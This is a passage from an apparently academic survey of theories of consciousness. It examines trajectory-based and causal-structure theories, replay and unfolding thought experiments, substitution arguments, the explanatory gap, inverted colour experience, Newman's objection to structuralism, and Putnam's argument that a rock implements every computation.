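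Balduzzi also calculated how long the experienced present lasts. In a network that handles each moment separately, integrity across time is zero because the moments never interact. He then considered simple systems whose memory of past inputs fades. When all memory faded at one rate, the measure gave a present of a single moment. With six different rates, the slowest with a timescale of 50 steps, it gave a present of 155 steps. He also found that neighbouring inputs produced unrelated sensitivities in random networks with 24 layers, but almost identical ones in networks with two layers. He compared the deep random network to William James's description of an infant's world as a "blooming, buzzing confusion".

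These results show that the measures vary sensibly with connections, memory and depth. They are not evidence that the measures track experience, because nobody has independent evidence of what, if anything, such networks experience. The hypothesis and Balduzzi's rule for finding subjects are still conjectures. He suggests testing the measures in brains by stimulating one site and recording the responses at others. During a generalised seizure, he expects high integrity and low transparency, because every site responds alike. He expects the opposite in dreamless sleep. The measures would fail if experience did not rise and fall with integral rank across waking, dreaming and anaesthesia.

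Balduzzi helped to develop integrated information theory, but his own hypothesis conflicts with it about silent neurons. Many of the units in his networks stay silent until their input passes a threshold. When a unit's input is well below the threshold, a small change in that input leaves the unit silent, so its sensitivity is zero. Disabling the unit would not change the table, so by his hypothesis it should not change the experience either.

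### Replaying recorded activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe a thought experiment that holds activity fixed while removing the interactions behind it. Experimenters record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then play the recording back in three steps:

1. A controller forces each neuron to repeat its recorded voltage, overriding any input from other neurons. The woman presses the button again, because the controller also drives the neurons that move her finger.
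2. The experimenters use light to block every synapse in her brain. Every neuron still fires as before, because the controller determines its firing.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and keep it alive, and the controller replays the activity in both pieces. Further cuts would eventually leave a scattering of separate neurons, all firing on time.

At each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether she experiences green. Anyone who says no at the first step must accept that identical spikes can occur with and without the experience, while anyone who says yes throughout must accept that scattered neurons can experience green. Gidon and colleagues think several well-known theories have the second consequence, including recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback between cortical areas. If feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a controller that makes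 them fire can replace it.

*A theory of single trajectories* also implies that the experience persists throughout, provided the trajectory consists of the recorded voltages. Its defenders could add synaptic currents to the trajectory, since blocking the synapses changes those. But Gidon and colleagues note that the replay could in principle include other processes, such as calcium levels and the release of neurotransmitters. If the replay reproduced everything in the trajectory, the theory would give no grounds for saying that the experience had gone.

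*A theory of trajectory spaces* implies at its first step that the replay does not preserve the woman's experience. Under the controller, her brain has only one possible trajectory, and a space with one point has no clusters or holes. The case is harder for Dynamical Emergence Theory. The replay preserves the current trajectory, and therefore the amount of experience, but it collapses the trajectory space and with it representational capacity. The amount of experience could then exceed the capacity that is supposed to limit it.

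According to *A theory of causal structure*, the answer is also no at the first step. The controller determines every spike, so no neuron affects any other, and Φ is zero. By Balduzzi's measures, the brain has no integrity, because a small change in one neuron no longer affects the rest.

Defenders of theories on which the woman does not experience green have to explain why she still reports it. They can reply that her report is no longer evidence of her experience, because the controller would have made her press the button even if the light had been red. This is a good reply, since nobody would treat a recording of a voice saying "green" as evidence of experience either.

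### A controller that does nothing

The reply is less convincing in a later version of the case. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated one node and made only one neuron fire. Its controller monitored each neuron and injected current only when the neuron's voltage differed from the recording.

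When the simulated light was red, the controller supplied the input needed to reproduce a recording made under green light. When the light was green, the activity already matched the recording, so the controller injected no current and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with it switched off. But if the light had been red, the controller would have forced the network to respond as if it were green, so it ruled out every other trajectory without affecting the one that occurred.

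This is essentially the blocking device that posed a problem for the geometric theory in the tomato case. The simulation shows that such a device is coherent, at least in a simple model. In a real brain, random fluctuations would differ between the recording and the replay, so the controller would have to keep injecting small currents.

An idle controller makes no difference to the woman's experience under a theory of single trajectories, but abolishes it under a theory of trajectory spaces. Integrated information theory also appears to imply that the experience is abolished, because it ties experience to what would happen if each neuron were in some other state, and the controller would cancel the effects of any such change. But here the green light causes the woman's report in the ordinary way, through neurons that affect one another, so her report is harder to dismiss.

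A causal theorist could instead count only the interactions that actually take place. The idle controller would then leave the experience unchanged, while the full replay would still eliminate it. Many people would probably prefer these conclusions. But Φ depends on how a mechanism would respond across all its possible states, so the theorist would need a different definition of causal structure.

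Tim Maudlin's 1989 paper *Computation and Consciousness* describes a machine that goes through the same sequence of states that a supposedly conscious computation would go through for one particular input. The machine could not handle any other input, so it does not carry out the computation. Maudlin then adds machinery that would take over if the input were different. With the original input, the added machinery never moves, but the enlarged machine does carry out the computation. Anyone who holds that the computation is enough for consciousness must therefore say that motionless machinery can make the difference between a conscious machine and an unconscious one.

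Maudlin finds this unacceptable because he assumes that whether a system is conscious over a period depends on its physical activity during that period. A theory of single trajectories makes the same assumption. The assumption is false on theories of trajectory spaces and of causal structure, which already allow a neuron to contribute to experience through what it would have done under other conditions. Maudlin's result is a surprising consequence of these theories, but not a contradiction in them.

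### The same behaviour from a different organisation

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues published the unfolding argument against integrated information theory and similar theories in 2019. Hanson and Walker restate it in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). A feed-forward system can perfectly reproduce the behaviour of any conscious system that has feedback and a positive Φ, but its own Φ is zero because it has no feedback.

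To see how unfolding works, consider one unit that switches on when it receives an input and then keeps itself on through feedback. An engineer can replace it with three copies, each of which acts at one moment and then falls silent. Each copy takes the current input together with the signal from the copy before it:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Single unit with feedback | 0 | 1 | 1 |
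| First copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third copy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the system's output is on whenever any copy is on, it matches the single unit's output. The same method works for a large network, but unfolding one hour of activity in one-millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of every neuron.

Suppose that two systems, one with feedback and one unfolded, both report seeing green. Integrated information theory implies that the first may be conscious and the second is not. If scientists accept both reports, the theory is false. If they reject the unfolded system's report only because the theory implies that the system is not conscious, they cannot use reports to test the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

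The argument also applies to trajectory theories, even though the distances between possible trajectories over all three moments are the same in both systems, because each copy takes over the original unit's value for one moment. The geometric theory deals with trajectories of a fixed duration, which can start at different times. In the original unit, being on for two moments is the same trajectory whenever it starts. In the unfolded system, it involves the first and second copies if it starts at moment 1, and the second and third if it starts at moment 2. The distance between these two trajectories is 2, although each is only about 1.4 from complete silence.

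The original unit has three possible two-moment trajectories, and the unfolded system has five. In a brain-sized version, seeing red at noon and seeing it again an hour later would occupy distant parts of the trajectory space. The geometric theory would imply that the two experiences had little in common, even though the system reported them as the same.

Dynamical Emergence Theory gives a better answer by grouping all the states in which at least one copy is on into one macrostate and treating silence as another. These macrostates predict what follows as well as the original unit's states do. Both systems therefore take the same path through their macrostates and should have experiences of the same nature. The amount of experience could still differ because their detailed trajectories differ.

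Balduzzi's measures also offer some protection. They can be above zero for a feed-forward network, and if two systems always give the same outputs for the same inputs, those outputs are equally sensitive to small changes in the inputs. However, his rule for finding subjects may select different parts of the two systems. The systems will also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their connections, because one reuses a connection that the other has copied many times.

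### Substitutions and replies

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the problem in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). An experiment on consciousness uses one kind of data, such as reports, to infer what a person experiences, and another, such as brain recordings, to derive a theory's prediction. A substitution replaces one system with another that yields the same inference but may yield a different prediction. If the predictions differ, at least one must disagree with the inferred experience. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the two kinds of data can vary independently, some substitutions falsify the theory. They think this affects almost all contemporary theories. Making the predictions depend entirely on the reports would not help, because no experiment could then count against the theory.

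Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) emphasises what he calls universal substitutions, which leave every inference unchanged but change all of a theory's predictions. He leaves open how much a substitution that changed only some predictions would count against a theory. Universal substitutions change either a system's causal structure, as unfolding does, or its algorithm. For anyone who accepts the button press as a report, the replay case also works as a substitution against theories of causal structure and of trajectory spaces, but not against a theory of single trajectories, whose prediction stays the same.

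Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that the argument does not apply to a broad class of functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do. Using examples from neural networks and Turing machines, Ganesh argues that no substitutions exist for these theories. This reply does not help integrated information theory, which allows two systems to do the same things but differ in experience. It might help a version of Dynamical Emergence Theory that defined macrostates by their role in producing behaviour, but that version would have to avoid tying experience so closely to behaviour that no report could contradict the theory.

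Defenders of integrated information theory can instead deny that reports are the only evidence. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun took this approach in a 2020 reply to the unfolding argument, which they said relies on behaviourist or functionalist assumptions. On this view, people know from their own case that experience is unified and specific, and a theory can start from there. Michael Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that first-person experience cannot rescue theories of causal structure. One difficulty is that an unfolded copy of a defender would also insist that its experience was unified and cite the same evidence.

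A more modest defence is that scientists often extend a well-supported theory to cases they cannot test, such as an unfolded brain, which nobody has built. If integrated information theory correctly predicted ordinary people's reports in a wide range of conditions, that success would be some reason to trust its implications for unusual systems. But in ordinary brains, connections, activity and reports usually change together, so the same success might support a theory based on trajectories of activity equally well.

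## The view that a mapping leaves feeling unexplained

Theorists disagree about whether trajectories or causal structure fix experience, but a sceptic can raise the same objection to both views. Suppose researchers had a function that could always correctly identify a person's experience from a recording of their brain. They would know that one kind of activity goes with seeing red and another with smelling coffee, but not why either feels like anything. A narrower objection is that, even if the activity does feel like something, its structure doesn't settle *what* it feels like.

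### Doing and feeling

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put the broader objection to Edelman directly. His essay *Doing, Feeling, Meaning And Explaining* (2011), published in an online forum of the National Humanities Center, separates what people do from what they feel. Doing includes sorting colours, recognising a face and saying "ouch". Harnad thinks science can explain all of this by Alan Turing's method of designing a robot that can do whatever a human can and seeing what mechanism makes it work. But he argues that explaining feeling is impossible.

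In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do* (2011) and other replies from the same forum, Harnad disputes the common view that people pull a hand out of a fire because it hurts, and that pain evolved for that purpose. He argues that survival required only the movement. A mechanism that detected tissue damage and withdrew the hand would have been enough, and simple robots already have one. Machines that presumably feel nothing can also learn from damage, so pain does not seem necessary for learning to avoid fires either.

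Harnad applies the same reasoning to Edelman's work on just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that people can detect. Suppose every just noticeable difference between two shades of red had a counterpart in neural activity. Judging that the shades differ is something a person does, and the activity is something her brain does, so the match connects one kind of doing with another. Harnad calls it "an input/output isomorphism, not an input/feeling isomorphism". In the 2012 online discussion with Edelman, he accepted that just noticeable differences also feel like something and that these feelings correlate with the activity too, but he objects that the correlation doesn't explain why the differences feel like anything.

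Edelman replied that the more a system's trajectory space has holes that persist across scales, "the more its doings are feelings". Harnad asked how the doings *become* feelings. He had earlier imagined a toy robot that could only judge whether two round shapes were the same, and asked when it would begin to feel something if engineers gradually gave it more human abilities. According to the geometric theory, feeling should increase as the robot's trajectory space gains structure. But Harnad can still ask why this kind of structure, rather than another, should come with feeling.

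Harnad also objected to Edelman's emphasis on time. Robots already combine their internal activity over time, so if that explained why people feel, it would also explain why robots feel. Harnad thinks today's robots feel nothing. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on temporal integration alone, but Edelman also requires a structured trajectory space, and he can reply that these robots lack one.

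Harnad's argument depends on keeping doing and feeling apart, but not on the possibility of an unfeeling duplicate of a human being. He believes that a robot able to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime, would feel, though he can't explain why. Another participant in the 2012 discussion suggested that feeling might be one of the things organisms do, in which case a complete account of doing would include it. Harnad answered that explanations of doing seem to succeed without mentioning feeling, except to note that it is present. That is true of robots and reflexes, but nobody yet has a complete explanation of what a human brain does, so it is harder to be sure what such an explanation could leave out.

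### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

In 1983, Joseph Levine gave this objection one of its usual names, the "explanatory gap", by comparing pain with heat. Physicists can explain how moving molecules expand the mercury in a thermometer and burn skin, which leaves little of the ordinary idea of heat unexplained. A neuroscientist might similarly explain how the firing of certain nerve fibres makes people cry out and avoid injury. But the ordinary idea of pain also includes how it feels, and the neuroscientist would not have explained why the firing should feel that way.

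In the 1990s, David Chalmers distinguished the "hard" problem of why brain processes come with experience from the "easy" problems of how the brain tells stimuli apart, uses information and produces reports. The easy problems may take centuries to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like.

Levine thinks the gap is in what people can explain, and that pain may still be a physical process, whereas Chalmers infers that experience is something further, which laws of nature connect to physical processes. Harnad is closer to Levine, since he describes himself as a physicalist and says his question is about the causal role of feeling. Chalmers therefore rejects the claim that an experience *is* a trajectory, while Levine and Harnad could accept it and still say it leaves something unexplained.

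In his argument, Chalmers assumes that natural science explains only structure and function. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, considers this view of science too narrow and attributes the gap to a presupposition shared by the standard accounts of scientific explanation, that different people can identify the thing they are explaining. Two people can check that they mean the same temperature, but they may have no way to check that they mean the same experience of red. If Kleiner is right, the gap would remain under a broader view of explanation that kept this presupposition.

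### Whether an identity needs an explanation

A participant in the 2012 discussion asked Edelman whether neural activity generates experience or *is* experience. He answered that it is experience. If activity generated experience, there would be a further process to describe, perhaps with a measurable delay, but there is no such process if the two are identical.

Many philosophers argue that an identity needs evidence but no explanation. A biographer can explain why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, and can cite documents showing that both names belong to one man, but it would make no sense to ask her why Clemens was accompanied by Twain. David Papineau argues that people make the same mistake when they ask why brain activity gives rise to experience, because they treat one thing as two. He suggests that the question is tempting because people who think about pain often imagine it,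 and so have an experience a little like it. Thinking about neurons has no such effect, so a description of neurons seems to leave the pain out even if it refers to the same thing.

Levine's comparison with heat suggests a reply. Physics makes sense of the claim that heat is molecular motion by explaining how molecular motion does what people knew heat to do. No one can yet derive the look of red from a trajectory in the same way. Papineau could answer that an identity may be true and well supported even if nobody can derive it. The support would come from the correspondence between experiences and trajectories, and from the fact that supposing one thing is simpler than supposing two.

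Edelman offered a less helpful comparison with electric charge. Nobody considers a theory of how charge affects electrons incomplete because it does not say what charge is or why electrons have it. Harnad replied that explanations have to stop at the basic forces of nature, and that feeling is not one of them. Harnad is right that the cases differ, and the comparison also fits poorly with Edelman's own view. Physicists treat charge as basic because they do not identify it with anything else. If feeling had the same status, it would be an additional basic feature of the world, as Chalmers believes.

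At the end of the exchange, Edelman described the theory as an explanatory move that identifies feelings with the dynamics of certain systems, and said that the rest was details for anyone who accepted such a move in principle. Harnad said that he could not accept it, so there was no need for the details. By then both agreed that feelings are physical and correlate with neural activity. They still disagreed about whether stating an identity can count as explaining something.

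Even someone on Edelman's side who accepts identities without explanation needs a reason to identify experience with a path through a trajectory space rather than with the causal structures of integrated information theory. The explanatory gap is not a reason to prefer either, because it is equally wide for both.

Edelman also thinks that asking why a tomato looks *this* way is a category mistake, and that the only answer it deserves is "Because". Harnad replied that he was asking why it looks any way at all. Yet the question Edelman dismissed is fair to ask of the geometric theory that an experience's place among other experiences makes it the experience it is.

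### Exchanging three hues

John Locke described a version of inverted experience in the seventeenth century. Suppose a man sees green where others see red, and vice versa. He learned colour words by looking at the same objects as everyone else, so he calls tomatoes "red" and grass "green". Whether anyone could discover the inversion depends on how alike the colours look.

Take just red, green and blue, and let a number stand for how different any two of them look. In one invented case the differences are 3, 4 and 5, and in another they are 4, 4 and 3:

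| Pair of hues | First case | First case, red and green exchanged | Second case | Second case, red and green exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, the man's reports would reveal the exchange. Other people would say that a tomato differs from the sky by 4, but he would say 5, because the tomato looks green to him. His reports would reveal any other exchange too, because each hue has its own pair of differences from the other two: 3 and 4 for red, 3 and 5 for green, and 4 and 5 for blue. In the second case, red and green both differ from blue by 4, so exchanging them would not change anything the man could report about similarity. Exchanging blue with either one would change his reports, because blue is the only hue that differs from both others by 4.

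If the neural trajectories for the three hues also lie 4, 4 and 3 apart, a theorist can match them to the hues in two ways, both of which are isomorphisms. The structure therefore does not determine which trajectory is the experience of red.

Even in the first case, another creature might have three qualities unlike any that humans experience, which also differ by 3, 4 and 5. A structuralist, who thinks that an experience's relations make it the experience it is, will answer that these qualities are red, green and blue. The structuralist may be right, but the triangle's asymmetry does not establish this, because it only rules out rearranging the three hues among themselves.

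### What relabelling leaves undetermined

Kleiner turns examples of this kind into a general result. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to find out whether two people share it. Each person can still label such aspects and report how they are related. Kleiner asks people to choose labels that preserve these relations. Together, the labels form an "experience space".

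The labels are partly arbitrary. In the second case above, a woman could swap the labels she uses for red and green without changing any of the recorded differences. Such a swap is an automorphism, a rearrangement that preserves all of a structure's relations. Two labels belong to the same class if an automorphism can turn one into the other, so in the second case red and green form one class and blue forms another. Kleiner argues that individual labels mean something only to the person who uses them, and that scientists can compare only classes across people.

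A sequence of reports can be informative even when a single report is not. If the woman reports red and then green, she could equally have used the labels the other way round, but no relabelling would make both reports red. So a scientist can learn that her experience changed without learning which hue came first.

A theory that links experiences to brain states must allow the same freedom. Suppose it pairs brain state P with red and Q with green. If the woman swaps her labels for red and green, P is now paired with green, which the theory forbids, even though only her choice of words has changed. Kleiner concludes that a well-defined theory must have a symmetry, meaning that every permitted relabelling turns the histories the theory allows into histories it also allows. He compares this to general relativity, whose laws hold under any choice of coordinates.

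One way to meet this condition is to say only that P and Q each go with some member of the red–green class, but that discards the difference between them. The alternative is to swap P and Q whenever the labels change, so that pairing P with red becomes pairing Q with green, which the theory allows. This works only if every possible sequence of brain states remains possible when P and Q are swapped. The invented four-state system, in which the pairs AB and CD are interchangeable, has a symmetry of this kind. P and Q can then correspond to different experiences in the theory, although it does not determine which one is red. Kleiner considers this an advance over describing experiences by their labels alone.

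The result depends on what people can recognise and compare. Kleiner assumes that someone can recognise an experience as one she has had before, because otherwise she could not use a label consistently. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of private language, Harnad raises the difficulty that nothing seems able to reveal an error in this recognition. If a man's colours slowly changed places and his memories changed to match, he would notice nothing. Kleiner also assumes that people can compare the *relations* between their experiences even when they cannot compare the experiences themselves. His method has to leave out any relation they cannot compare, which may permit more relabellings.

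The most disputable assumption is that some aspects of experience are non-collatable. If none are, experiences cannot be relabelled, and every theory meets the condition automatically. An identity theorist might propose comparing experiences by the rule that two people share an experience whenever they share the relevant trajectory. Kleiner holds that no one could test this rule without already being able to compare the experiences. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could confirm the rule, but not a reason to think it false. His result limits what reports can establish about experiences, and he thinks there is a fact about which experience in a class a person is having.

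Two people may both say "green" when they see light of 510 nanometres and still have different experiences, so tying labels to wavelengths does not solve the problem. Kleiner says that a study comparing that word with neural activity investigates how the brain responds to the wavelength, not how the brain is related to the experience of green.

### Newman's objection

A much older argument casts doubt on purely structural knowledge of any kind. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that people know only the structure of the physical causes of their perceptions. They know the pattern of relations among the causes, but not what the causes or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough members has relations that fit any given pattern.

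For example, someone could assign a distance of 3 between a spoon and a hat, 4 between the spoon and a bus ticket, and 5 between the hat and the ticket. These objects would then have the same structure as the three hues in the first case. The relation is artificial, but someone who claims only that *some* relation has this structure has not excluded artificial ones. Russell conceded that such a claim implies nothing about the objects except that there are enough of them.

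In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) makes a closely related argument about isomorphisms between experience and the physical world. If only one side comes with a structure, a theorist can define the other side's structure to match it. Fekete and Edelman's claim that the trajectory space is isomorphic to the domain of experience therefore has content only if they specify both structures independently. If a theorist could set the distances between trajectories at will, any three distinct trajectories would match three hues with pairwise differences of 3, 4 and 5.

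Russell's defenders usually restrict the relations that count, for example to causal ones. Fekete and Edelman can similarly count only those distances between trajectories that the brain's own dynamics justify. This answers the objection for neural activity. For experience, they need to say that the numbers measure how alike two colours *look*, since otherwise the spoon, the hat and the ticket would serve just as well. But people know what it is for colours to look alike because they have seen colours, so a theorist who relies on that knowledge has used more than abstract structure to pick out the relation.

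Newman's objection is therefore much less damaging to a claim of correspondence than to the claim that an abstract structural description captures everything about experience. Defenders of correspondence can use people's acquaintance with colour to say what they are matching, but someone who makes the stronger claim has to explain how a description that omits this acquaintance could be complete.

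### The structuralist replies

Neurophenomenal structuralists agree with the sceptics that nobody can characterise the experience of blue in isolation. They conclude that an experience is defined by its relations to other experiences. Like Fekete and Edelman, they also hold that neural activity mirrors these relations.

*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes how researchers measure the relations. In a typical experiment, people see a blue sample and say whether purple or orange resembles it more. An algorithm then arranges all the colours, placing the ones that people judge similar close together. The hues form a ring, although the wavelengths of light lie along a line, so the arrangement is not simply a copy of the physical stimulus.

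Paßler and Doerig argue that a matching neural structure is not enough. They borrow Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill as it crawls about. The likeness is an accident, because Churchill's appearance had no influence on the ant. A neural structure could match a set of experiences by accident too. They therefore require the brain to be able to exploit the structure, meaning that later processes must respond to its relations and carry them through to behaviour.

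Suppose three trajectories in one brain area lie 3, 4 and 5 apart, but the areas receiving its output respond only to the total activity, which is the same for all three. An experimenter would find that these distances perfectly match the differences between the three hues, yet the person could not use the distances to tell the hues apart. By Paßler and Doerig's standard, these distances do not underlie her experience of colour. The standard also excludes most of the artificial relations that Newman's objection relies on, because no brain process responds to them.

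Paßler and Doerig infer that what a pattern of activity represents depends on its "computational context", including the processes that use it. Fekete and Edelman want activity to have its structure without an interpreter. The two positions are compatible if the trajectory belongs to the whole brain, since it then includes the interpreting processes. But if Paßler and Doerig are right, nobody could identify an experience from the geometry of activity in a single brain area. They also reject anatomical and causal structures as candidates, arguing that these cannot shape behaviour in the required way. That argument would count against integrated information theory.

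This reply to Newman would not satisfy Harnad. Paßler and Doerig acknowledge that researchers directly study a mapping between brain and behaviour, using similarity judgements as a proxy for experience. They regard this as a limit on measurement and assume that, under normal conditions, reports reflect what people experience. Harnad would see the mapping as another match between two kinds of doing, brain activity and behaviour, that leaves feeling unexplained.

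Structuralists have a stronger reply to inverted experience. Kleiner's 2024 paper shows that structure singles out every experience in a domain only if the domain's only automorphism is the one that leaves everything in place. The three hues meet this condition in the first case but not in the second. Many spaces used in science don't meet it either, including the ordinary plane, which one can rotate without changing any distance.

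Real colour experience may be too asymmetrical for colours to be swapped without detection. Kleiner points out that the usual inversion scenario assumes a fairly uniform colour space, whereas CIELAB, the closest approximation he knows of, is very uneven. Paßler and Doerig note that some blues look darker than yellows, so exchanging the two would change judgements of brightness. Pleasantness and other features of colour experience could remove any remaining symmetry, in which case asking enough questions would reveal an inversion like the one Locke imagined.

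How widely this reply applies depends on measurements that are hard to make. If two differences were 4 and 4.1, an exchange would alter the structure, but ordinary variation in people's judgements might hide the change. Researchers also know much less about some senses than about colour. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged smells in a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He had chosen the primaries with two collaborators during a walk through a botanical garden, and critics objected to the lack of statistical support. Researchers still dispute how many dimensions the space of smells has, and until they know its shape, they cannot tell whether it permits an inversion.

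Scientists can use structural methods even if colour space is symmetrical. Kleiner distinguishes *structural* research, which describes experience mathematically and which a dualist could do, from *structuralist* research, which is based on the view that relations determine which experience is which. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, also describe experiences through their relations, while allowing that these relations may not capture everything the experiences contain.

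Kleiner defends the methods on practical grounds. A theory that only sorts stimuli into conscious and unconscious is easy to invent, while one that has to yield a whole space of experiences can be wrong in many more places. A good map of experience could also make short reports more informative, much as a hiker with a map can find her position from the angles between three landmarks. But he doubts that the methods will capture everything, because it is unclear whether mathematics can represent the sense of being a self, or whether structure can capture whatever intrinsic quality an experience has rather than only what surrounds it.

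Kleiner also criticizes the use of isomorphisms as explanations. An isomorphism matches points in two structures that are already given, so it cannot explain why experience has its structure or how that structure would differ if the brain were different. He draws an analogy with a computer game, whose code produces a detailed visual scene without having the scene's structure. A brain could produce the structure of experience in a similar way, in which case a search for a neural replica of that structure would fail.

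Fekete and Edelman can answer part of this criticism because, on their theory, the trajectory space depends on the connections between neurons. In principle, they could calculate how changing those connections would alter the space, and predict from it that a person would find two colours more alike than before. The calculation, rather than the isomorphism alone, would show what would happen if things were different. It would explain the pattern of the person's similarity judgements, though Harnad would still ask why making them feels like anything.

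## Whether the mapping is a fact about the brain or a choice of the observer

To calculate how new connections would change a trajectory space, a researcher would first have to decide which variables to include, how finely to measure them and where the system ends. Theories based on trajectories require the structure of an experience to belong to the brain itself. If that structure depends on such decisions, and nothing about the brain determines how to make them, the theories don't meet this requirement.

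### A rock that computes

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument with a rock and an abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings affect it all the time, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam divides seven minutes into seven stretches and labels them:

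| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

"A" now means "1, 3, 5 or 7" and "B" means "2, 4 or 6", so the rock alternates between A and B just as the machine does. The same method would match the rock to any other series of states. If carrying out the right computation were enough for experience, the rock would have every experience a brain can have.

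Chalmers replies that a machine's rules cover what it would do as well as what it does. The machine goes from A to B however it got into A. But if someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that has no label. And if the machine also has a rule taking it from C to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to C. Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the machine, which is no more impressive than a wind-up toy that repeats a person's movements from a single day.

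Requiring the right counterfactuals still allows arbitrary mappings, as Chalmers shows by repairing Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which passes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. An observer can then label the combinations of clock and dial states so that all the machine's rules hold, including rules that never come into play. This works for any machine without inputs, and also for machines with inputs if the system keeps a record of everything it has received. One program might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers reluctantly accepts that a device running the first program also counts as running the second if it has a dial and a record of its inputs.

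He therefore turns to machines whose states have several parts. Each part must occupy its own region of the physical system and respond to the other parts as the rules require. False matches are still possible in principle, but every part would have to store the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the stored record triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, which is more than any rock can store.

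Chalmers's answer depends on the assumption that what a system would have done matters to its experience. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) rejects that assumption, and defends only the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system matches one run of a given program. Defenders of the geometric theory can accept Chalmers's answer, since they already hold that unrealised trajectories help to determine experience. Defenders of a single-trajectory theory cannot, and would have to reject an earlier step in Putnam's argument, where he treats states 1, 3, 5 and 7 as the same, on the grounds that nothing about the rock makes them alike.

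Dynamical Emergence Theory also groups detailed states, but only into macrostates whose boundaries the dynamics preserve. Suppose a clock's hand steps through twelve positions. There are more than four million ways to group the positions, but only six have the Markov property, meaning that the current group predicts the next as well as the whole history would. Two of the six are trivial: one group of twelve, and twelve groups of one. In the other four, the hand cycles through two, three, four or six groups. The cycle of two is Putnam's ABAB again, but this time the counterfactuals hold, because the hand would go from an odd position to an even one wherever it started. So the Markov property excludes almost all the arbitrary groupings but leaves several. Requiring macrostates to last would exclude the four cycles, because the hand changes group at every step.

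### Normal conditions

Fekete and colleagues build counterfactuals into their definition of implementation. A physical system implements a model if its elements match the model's elements one to one, the states of each element also match one to one, and both follow the same transition rules across everything the system could do under normal conditions. These conditions include limits on elements and inputs, any dependencies between elements, and sometimes how often each input occurs.

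Experiments could answer some questions about normal conditions. Fekete and colleagues discuss a brain in a vat, where brain tissue produces much poorer spontaneous activity than a brain in a body. If a steady supply of the right chemicals restored the activity, the body would merely provide normal conditions. But if the chemicals had to change from moment to moment in response to the activity, the vat would be imitating a body, and a model of the brain's dynamics would have to include bodily variables.

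Suppose a woman moves permanently to a polar station where everything is black, white or grey. If coloured light is no longer one of her normal inputs, her trajectory space may have shrunk, and the geometric theory implies that even the snow may look different to her. If coloured light still counts as normal, something must make it normal. That could be her past or the environment in which humans evolved, but neither is part of her brain's present dynamics. Fekete and colleagues might answer that her brain can still produce the trajectories for colours when she dreams, but this would cover only the trajectories it can produce without coloured light.

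### Variables, grain, duration and distance

If an experience is a trajectory, Edelman and Fekete ask, which system's trajectory is it? "The brain" is an incomplete answer, because a brain has spikes, graded voltages, metabolism, diffusing chemicals and particles moving inside atomic nuclei. A scientist who studies behaviour can test whether a process matters by checking whether it affects what the animal does. To matter for experience, a process has to make a difference to the system itself, which Edelman and Fekete admit is very hard to test.

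They do offer a way to exclude some variables. The electrical behaviour of a piece of silicon does not depend on what happens inside its nuclei, because disturbing them takes an enormous amount of energy. The same is true of the nuclei in a brain, so a theorist can ignore them. This is a good rule because the brain's physics determines what to leave out. But it still leaves every level from the atom upwards, where processes constantly affect one another.

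The choice of grain includes how to group the values of each variable. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate with three bands of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. An observer who counts only high voltages as "on" will find that the gate computes AND, while one who also counts middle voltages as "on" will find that it computes OR.

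A structuralist might not be troubled by this, because AND and OR have the same structure with "on" and "off" exchanged. The ambiguity is worse when gates are combined. Another of Shagrir's gates gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if either is low, and a middle output otherwise, so it computes AND on both readings. Suppose it receives the first gate's output and a third input:

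| What counts as "on" | First gate | Second gate | Combinations of the three inputs that turn the circuit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | AND | AND | 1 of 8 |
| Middle or high | OR | AND | 3 of 8 |

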